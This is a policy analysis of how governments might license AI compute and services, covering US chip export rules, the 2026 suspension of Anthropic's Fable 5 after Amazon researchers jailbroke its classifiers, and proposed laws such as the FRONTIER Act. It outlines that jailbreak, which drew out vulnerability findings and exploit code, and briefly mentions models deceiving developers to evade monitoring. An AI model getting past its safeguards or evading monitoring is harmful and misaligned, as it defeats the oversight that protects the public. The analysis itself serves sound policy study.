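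Operators must count linked data centres together. Data centres are linked when they share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they run as a unit, and a digital connection is enough. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must also count its separate restricted customers together. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the trigger, but together they have 12.7 million.

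Under a 2023 control, as the Bureau reads it, a supplier already needed a licence if a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese firm renting 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s would fall under this older test, although it would have access to only 9.5 million TPP. If it rented 800 out of 10,000, it would be a minor customer but would trigger the new rule.

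### Permission after the sale

An export licence normally concerns a shipment, and the seller's part ends when the goods arrive. The new rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre lawfully imports chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a restricted company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence even if the chips have not moved. Whoever has the chips must get that licence, whether or not they took part in the original purchase. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for operators with American headquarters.

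The rule is therefore an operating authorisation where the customer is a restricted company. Operators who were already serving such companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. An operator who has applied but has no answer from the Bureau by then risks a penalty for carrying on, so the rule is default-off. But the penalty is that the operator may "face future export restrictions", which would not stop the installed chips from working or the rent from coming in. The threat will worry an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips much more than one that is content with the machines it has.

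In practice, the power to disconnect a customer may come from private contracts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to include a right to audit customers' use and to suspend or terminate service. It also suggests that lenders include export compliance in their loan conditions. A safety regulator would want similar clauses to those the industry is now drafting for export compliance.

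A separate part of the rule controls the supply of chips by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau considers the risk of chips reaching forbidden buyers through these countries unacceptably high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions.

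### The rule it replaced

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. That rule was much broader, setting up licensing for advanced chips almost worldwide and dividing countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, embargoed countries could expect refusal, and each of the rest had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s, or half of the imaginary company's cluster. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

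Large data-centre companies could apply for a standing authorisation, with continuing duties, that let them build abroad without asking each time. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that American and allied holders had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. They also had to give the Bureau 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to a copy of the regulations published by CustomsMobile. In form, this authorisation was closer to a data-centre licence than anything in the November rule, although its conditions concerned where the chips were and how well the company protected them. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it never did.

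The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, so it combined an operating authorisation with a direct control on models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the control on weights was dropped along with the rest of the rule. In export law at least, the US government has shifted its focus from models to the hardware that runs them.

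### Doubts about the legal footing

In 2009 the Bureau advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. WilmerHale adds that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill, so opponents can argue that the Bureau acted without a power it had sought.

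The Bureau can answer that it is regulating chips, which are plainly goods, and that it has long attached conditions to how foreign buyers use them. This seems a reasonable defence of the rule on change of use. It is weaker where the Bureau claims that its 2023 control already covered some rentals, and where it encourages companies to report their own past violations. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and for years the Bureau's published advice suggested the opposite.

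### What it would take to serve safety

Whether a project needs a licence depends on who the customer is, regardless of what the model can do, how its developer tested it or what safeguards it has. Suppose a Chinese retailer wants to use 800 H100s in a Norwegian data centre to run an assistant for its shoppers. That project requires a licence. If a European start-up wants 50,000 H100s in the same data centre to train a model with advanced skills in biology, and has done no safety testing, its project needs no licence unless it is working for a restricted company.

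There is a sensible argument for regulating by ownership, because the Bureau fears that hostile governments will use AI for weapons and cyber-attacks, and a data centre can check who owns a company but not whether a model is safe. But danger can also come from customers in countries that raise no concern, and the rule would need several changes to reduce it.

A safety rule would have to apply to all customers above a certain size, including American ones, and to developers that own their data centres. Section 744.24 cannot support such a rule because it governs exports, and the National Law Review observes that chips in an American data centre have not been exported. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a separate law, and it would be wise to make the power explicit, given the doubts about the present rule.

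The limit would also need different units for training a model and for running it. TPP measures processing speed, but a training run is measured by its total number of operations. A customer with 757 H100s would be under the limit, yet could reach about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and twice that in two. A limit on training should therefore count operations over the life of a project, including everything the developer rents from different providers. For a model in service, speed is the better measure because it determines how many copies can run at once.

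The licence would then have to depend on evidence about the model. The November rule has one provision that depends on what a customer is computing. It exempts systems used only "to rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content to users", provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption's scope is uncertain, since Katten find that the preamble seems to require a licence for existing services of this kind after 90 days. Exempting harmless uses is very different from auditing dangerous ones, but it shows that officials are willing to make access depend on purpose.

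The presumption of knowledge would be more useful to a safety regulator. Under the November rule, a data centre operator's inability to identify its customers counts against the supplier. A safety law could treat a missing audit the same way. A provider dealing with a large developer would have to assume the model had failed until the provider saw a current certificate. Developers would then have a strong reason to get audited, and providers could act without the regulator first having to prove that a model was dangerous.

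Lastly, refusing permission would have to stop the computing. An operator that ignores the November rule may lose its next shipment of chips, but only months or years later, long after a 29-day training run has ended. A safety law would need to make the provider suspend the job within hours and set the fine for failing to do so above the rent it collects.

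## The case for authorising the service offered to the public

A company that loses its chips or computing hours has to stop everything it does with them, including purely internal research. Authorising the service is a narrower control that applies only when the model serves customers or acts on other people's machines.

The argument for regulating the service is that a model can hurt people outside the company only through what it sends out, such as advice that helps a criminal, a program that runs on a hospital's server or a payment from somebody else's account. If the model runs on the company's own machines, all of these pass through connections that the company controls and can close. A regulator who governs those connections doesn't have to guess which training method, or how many FLOP, will produce a dangerous model.

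Training methods also change faster than laws. A compute threshold stops being a reliable guide to a model's ability when developers learn to get the same ability from a smaller training run, or when they improve a model after training. A rule on the service still applies after such changes, because the company still has to offer the resulting model to the public. The rule also leaves researchers free to try ideas that fail, and it doesn't require the company to show officials its code.

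Most of the evidence about a model also comes after release, when millions of people use it in ways that neither the developer nor the few teams of testers planned for. An official who decides only once, before launch, therefore has less information than at any later time. If officials can withdraw permission later, they can act on what customers, rivals and security researchers discover. Closing the service also leaves no copies of the model in circulation, as long as the company has kept the weights to itself.

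This argument assumes that little can go wrong before the public can use the model. Incidents inside laboratories cast doubt on that, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's service. But the argument is strong for a model that its developer serves to customers, and in June 2026 the United States government tried something close to this approach, after three days' experience of the product and using a law meant for other purposes.

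### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on its safeguards, especially *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

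The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's own statements mention the testing but not any approval.

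Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026), which gives this account from two unnamed sources, adds that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models.

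Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the government's decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on its own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had done the evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June often mention that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but they disagree on what the deadline applied to. The law firm HSF Kramer applies it to the Commerce Department's directive. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the government set it in a telephone call at 1 p.m., Washington time, when it told the company to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and gave no details. An official told Axios that the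 administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. The written directive reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The Anthropic source's account fits this sequence better, although it comes from one side. It would mean that the deadline passed at about 2.30 p.m., while both models were still working and before any legal order existed.

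The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign national anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of a copy. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

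Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans, and left its other models running.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic thought the government had misjudged what Amazon found. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small error is unlikely to let a dangerous one through. Anthropic believed Amazon's technique had only got requests within this safety margin past the classifiers. It checked whether other models could reproduce the results, and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

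If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was closed. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The administration complained partly that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). One official also gave Axios a different reason for the shutdown, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). Anthropic could address the jailbreak by repairing its classifiers, but it could not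 fix the government's security.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who used the models.

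On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "a license is no longer required" for either model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that his letter cited three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

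Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier that, by Anthropic's measurements, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier has also increased interruptions to harmless coding and debugging.

No licence has formally applied since then, but in practice the affair left Anthropic with something like a standing licence, subject to conditions and revocable by letter.

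### Stopping in hours, restarting in weeks

The service ended less than five hours after the letter arrived. A weekly chip licence would take three and a half days on average to have the same effect, and would need chips that do not yet exist. Lutnick could end the service with one letter to one company because Anthropic held the only copies of the weights and obeyed.

Restarting took 19 days. Some of that time was spent building and testing the new classifier, but nobody outside the talks could tell how much, because the department had never published what Anthropic would have to do. Four House members from both parties wrote to the department on 18 June to ask, among other things, what criteria would lift the restriction, who in the administration would decide, and by when (Members of Congress, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Even after the controls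 were lifted, Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The order also went much further than its stated purpose required. Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as the danger, but his rule covered every foreign national and so removed a product that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Mythos 5 also became unavailable, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and the users of Mythos 5 were vetted organisations defending their own systems. People who used Fable 5 to summarise contracts lost access along with those who used it to probe software for flaws.

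Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that the breadth was intentional. In its view, officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down completely. In hours of phone calls before the letter, the government asked for both models to be taken down, without reference to nationality, which supports this reading.

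In principle, officials could have issued a narrower order. Fable 5 could already divert suspicious requests to a weaker model, so the order might have required it to divert everything connected with cybersecurity and left the rest of the service alone. But such an order relies on the classifiers, which had just failed. When officials cannot yet tell how extensive a vulnerability is, a complete stop for a day or two is easy to defend. It becomes harder to defend each week, particularly once the company has shown that weaker models can do the same things.

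Wrongly suspending a service also harms those who rely on it. Axios reported that allied countries lost cyber capabilities that depended on the models. Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian teams could no longer use them, and some European lawmakers took the affair as proof that Washington held a "kill switch" over their economies. According to HSF Kramer, the suspension also led Anthropic to change its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to let it obey a similar order without closing the whole service.

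### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Bureau privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the Bureau has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply one to the use of an AI model.

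The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is the most careful analysis of the letter. One regulation that Lutnick cited, 15 CFR 744.22, covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet his order applied to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

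The larger problem is whether providing the service counts as an "export". Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. A Fable 5 customer, however, sends a question and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights, the design or the code. The Bureau explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not amount to releasing it, which is consistent with its older advice on cloud computing.

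Commerce could reply that access to a model's answers is access to its technology, because a rival with enough questions and answers can train a copycat model. This practice is known as *distillation*, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do it. According to the essay, this reply is doubtful because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in America a finished program is not a release of technology, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for AI models but not for ordinary software.

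Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose theory the essay discusses, has suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to build a controlled item. That could justify a rule on such answers, but Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole and named no controlled item they would help to build.

The case for applying the order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights, and weakest for customers, who were nearly everyone it affected. Classifying the weights as a controlled item would have done little to strengthen the case for customers, and the category for doing so belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not being enforced.

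The House members also questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that this kind of letter did not require one.

No court has settled any of these points. Legion, represented by Spencer Fane, filed its suit on 23 June and dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling but chose to negotiate. Negotiating got its product back within three weeks, far sooner than most litigation would have, but left the next company to receive such a letter with no precedent to rely on.

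### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had set up a much gentler way of reviewing new models through Executive Order 14409. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the government filed it for publication on 4 June and published it on 5 June, all before the release of Fable 5. Other published accounts are inconsistent about the timing. HSF Kramer at one point presents the order as a reaction to the Fable affair, while Sobhan, writing on 1 July, places it "earlier this month".

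The order gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified set of tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was likely to be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The 30 days come before the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release.

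An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. The White House withdrew it on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The order gives officials no power to stop a release if they dislike what they find in those 30 days. Section 3(c) rules out reading the framework as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer may also decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as a possible gap, along with a threshold that officials might draw too narrowly and a review too short to find the danger.

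Yet section 3(c) limits only what officials may create under that section, and another clause preserves the departments' existing legal authority. Lutnick's letter relied on export law, so the executive order did not prevent it. In July, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. He answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

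That threat makes the review less voluntary than it looks. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Transformer concludes that the United States now effectively has a licensing regime, and "the worst version of one", because the government applies it after release and without a published standard.

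The point about pressure on developers is right, but a licence normally gives its holder something in return. A company with an approved drug knows that it may sell the drug until the regulator finds a reason to object, and knows what kinds of reason count. Anthropic let officials test Fable 5 before the launch and received a shutdown order three days after the launch. Executive Order 14409 would not protect a company that completes the 30 days from the same treatment.

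### Europe's power to recall, and American proposals

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission a written version of the power that Lutnick improvised. The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the Union. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

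The Act uses the word "request", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

If Fable 5 had worried the European Commission, a withdrawal would probably have come only after talks and commitments. In Anthropic's case the withdrawal came first, and the company made its commitments to end it. The European route protects a company far better against a mistake, but it would be slower in an emergency, and a fine that arrives months later may not deter a company whose model is earning well. Under that route, the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts.

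The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is named after an emergency stop. With such a switch, the service runs unless someone stops it, and the developer does not have to keep showing that the service is safe.

Anthropic argued in June that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company's draft bill relies on a court order, which can be obtained quickly. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. On that timetable, the government would have had to defend Fable 5's suspension to a judge before the suspension ended. Officials would have had to produce evidence,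 some of it perhaps classified, and a judge with no technical training would have had to weigh it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, who questioned Kessler about the June letter, has proposed a different approach, a company charter that must be renewed every ten years. The charter would bind the whole company, whichever models it sells. It is formally a continuous authorisation, but ten years is extremely long for this industry, and misconduct would wait five years on average for the next review. Fable 5, by comparison, was on sale for three days before its suspension. A ten-year review could examine longer-term conduct, such as whether a company has been honest with regulators or kept its promises to the public. The government would also need a faster power to deal with a dangerous service.

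### Continuous authorization in government computing

The best working precedent for requiring continuous permission to run software is the US government's rules for its own computers. A federal agency may not run an information system until a senior official, the *authorizing official*, has examined the security risks and signed an *authorization to operate*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, sets out the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The official accepts the risk on the agency's behalf and answers for the decision. If the official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, the agency must halt it.

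Authorisations traditionally run for a fixed term, which is up to three years in the Defense Department. Agencies therefore tend to do a lot of paperwork shortly before the deadline and pay much less attention in between, although a system can become unsafe within hours. To address this, NIST allows *ongoing authorization*. The agency must first have an ordinary authorisation and a working programme of continuous monitoring. The authorisation then no longer has an end date, and the official reconsiders the risk at agreed intervals and whenever an event, such as a breach or a major change to the system, warrants it.

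A 2022 Defense Department memorandum, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, requires more of the people who run a system, who must show that they monitor its security controls continuously, can detect and respond to attacks as they happen, and build their software through a secure, approved process. They can then update the software frequently without asking for a new authorisation each time.

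A regulator could treat an AI service in a similar way. The company would pass an audit before launch and then regularly send the regulator data, such as how often its classifiers miss a harmful request, which jailbreaks outsiders have reported and how long each took to fix. After a new model version or a credible report of a serious jailbreak, a named official would decide whether to keep authorising the service. Amazon's report would then have started a known procedure, and Anthropic would have known whom it had to satisfy. Much of the necessary data already exists. For example, Anthropic requires that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks.

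The precedent is weaker in two respects. An authorizing official works for the agency that runs the system and has full access to it, whereas a regulator of Anthropic or OpenAI would depend on the company's own measurements. Government security staff also work from a long catalogue of agreed controls, but the AI industry, as Anthropic acknowledges, has no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Officials could attach consequences to the score, such as a duty to divert certain requests above one level and suspend the service above another. Until such a measure exists, the regulator could collect plenty of monitoring data but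 would have no set threshold for withdrawing permission.

| Arrangement | Who may stop the service | Trigger | If nobody acts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter of June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no published test | The service runs until a letter arrives, then stays off | No timetable; the one known lawsuit ended without a ruling |
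| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | The developer volunteers its model | The release goes ahead | The government may look for up to 30 days but cannot refuse |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, within the EU | Breach of duties, or serious risk found by an evaluation | The service runs | EU courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court | A request for an order | The service runs | By the court |
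| Jayapal's company charter | Whoever decides on renewal | Ten years pass | The charter runs out | At each renewal |
| Continuous authorization to operate | The agency's authorizing official | Poor monitoring results or a security event | The system runs while monitoring results stay acceptable | At agreed intervals and after major events |

Only the charter and the government's computing rules are continuous authorisations. Lutnick's letter, Article 93 and the court order are powers to suspend a service that otherwise needs no permission. The executive order provides neither continuous authorisation nor a power to suspend. Even the computing rules depend on someone reading the monitoring results. To make a service truly off by default, a regulator would have to make the permission end automatically when the data stopped arriving or crossed a set limit.

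### Approving single actions

A permission can also cover far less than a whole service. One Internet-Draft proposes that an AI system should need a valid authorisation for each consequential action. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, and this one is an individual's proposal that the organisation has not endorsed. Under such a scheme, a bank or a company's database would refuse an instruction from an AI agent unless it came with a current, signed permission for that particular step. Officials could then stop one agent, or one kind of payment, without disturbing hundreds of millions of other users, which would avoid most of the overbreadth of the Fable 5 order. But a million agents that each took one such action a minute would need 1.44 billion approvals a day, so software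 would have to grant nearly all of them. People would decide beforehand which actions are consequential and what the software should refuse. An agent could also still act freely on any machine whose owner had not joined the scheme.

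## The case for rules on training and model weights

A model acquires its abilities in training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so its skill at finding software flaws, which alarmed officials in June 2026, was in the weights before either product had customers. Anthropic's classifiers blocked many requests that drew on this skill but did not remove it from the model. People who want to regulate training conclude that the state should intervene while a company is still deciding what to build and how to guard it.

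Supporters of these rules also point out that weights are easy to copy and move. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each make a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. When a regulator suspends a service, the company's customers lose access, but anyone who has stolen the file still has the model. If the company has published the weights, there may be thousands of copies and no single service to suspend.

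A regulator who monitors only the service has to wait for an outsider to notice a fault. Amazon's researchers found a fault in Fable 5 within days of its launch, but a model that a company uses only in-house has no customers or rivals to test it. If the law requires reports from inside the company, officials can learn what a model can do before the public can use it, and perhaps before the company has committed to releasing it.

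A small agency can also monitor large training runs more easily than requests to finished models, because there are far fewer runs. A refusal costs the company least before the run begins. By the end of the run, the imaginary company has spent $139 million on computing alone, at the rent assumed earlier, and its managers and investors have a strong reason to press for release.

Lawmakers have mostly responded with duties that apply once training compute reaches a certain amount. Other rules cover how a company stores or exports the weights, and a few proposals would require approval before a training run.

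### From estimate to duty under the AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company calculates this figure itself, and can do so by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a short piece of text the model learns from), it can instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. By this second method, training a model with 1.1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

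The company knows these figures before it starts. Article 52 requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will. The imaginary cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day of its run, but the two weeks begin when the company settles on its plan, so the Commission may receive the notice before training starts.

The company may then argue that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. If it doesn't, or if the Commission rejects the argument, Article 55 applies. The company must test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the buildings that house it against intruders. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so these duties can apply to a small but dangerous model.

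The company continues training throughout because the notice does not need a reply. If the company neglects its duties, the Commission can fine it and eventually restrict the model.

### American laws at ten times the size

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and required developers to tell the government about their training plans, safety tests and protection of the weights. California's legislature then passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above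 $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ but lets each large developer write its own safety plan, called a *frontier AI framework*. The developer must publish and follow the plan, and the state can seek penalties if it does not. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, who say all three states' laws appear to have influenced a federal draft that became the FRONTIER Act.

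| | Developers with heavier duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest civil penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
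| FRONTIER Act | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Bill in the House |

Utah's HB 286 used the same threshold and a similar revenue test, and passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

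A law like SB 53 holds a company to its own promises. This suits a field without agreement on the right tests, and it exposes a company that publishes one policy and follows another. But a company can comply easily by promising little, and the regulator cannot reject a weak plan before training starts.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House on 23 July. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company would become a frontier developer as soon as it began training such a model.

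A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would leave companies less room to promise little. Each large developer would use its framework to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, and an independent auditor would check its compliance every year. About every three months, the developer would send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It would also have to report specified incidents, such as the theft of weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

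Section 4(k) would in effect create a register of companies, though it at first looks like a continuous operating authorisation. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, renewed each year. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but contains nothing about safety, and the Under Secretary has no stated power to refuse a complete one. The clause's own penalty is $10,000 a day, about 0.2 per cent of the $4.8 million it costs to rent the imaginary cluster for a day.

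The bill does require inspectors to be licensed. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an *independent verification organisation* licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would judge whether the company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a sensible question, but answering it would mean estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

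If the verifier recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier has another week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself sets no penalty for a company that receives a bad opinion and does nothing further. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

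Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use when a catastrophe is imminent. The catastrophe would have to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that evades control. The order would also cover altered versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. Each day of disobedience could cost $10 million, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

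The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days, long enough to halt a 29-day training run for its full planned length. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the Secretary takes no further action, the order expires and the model may run again.

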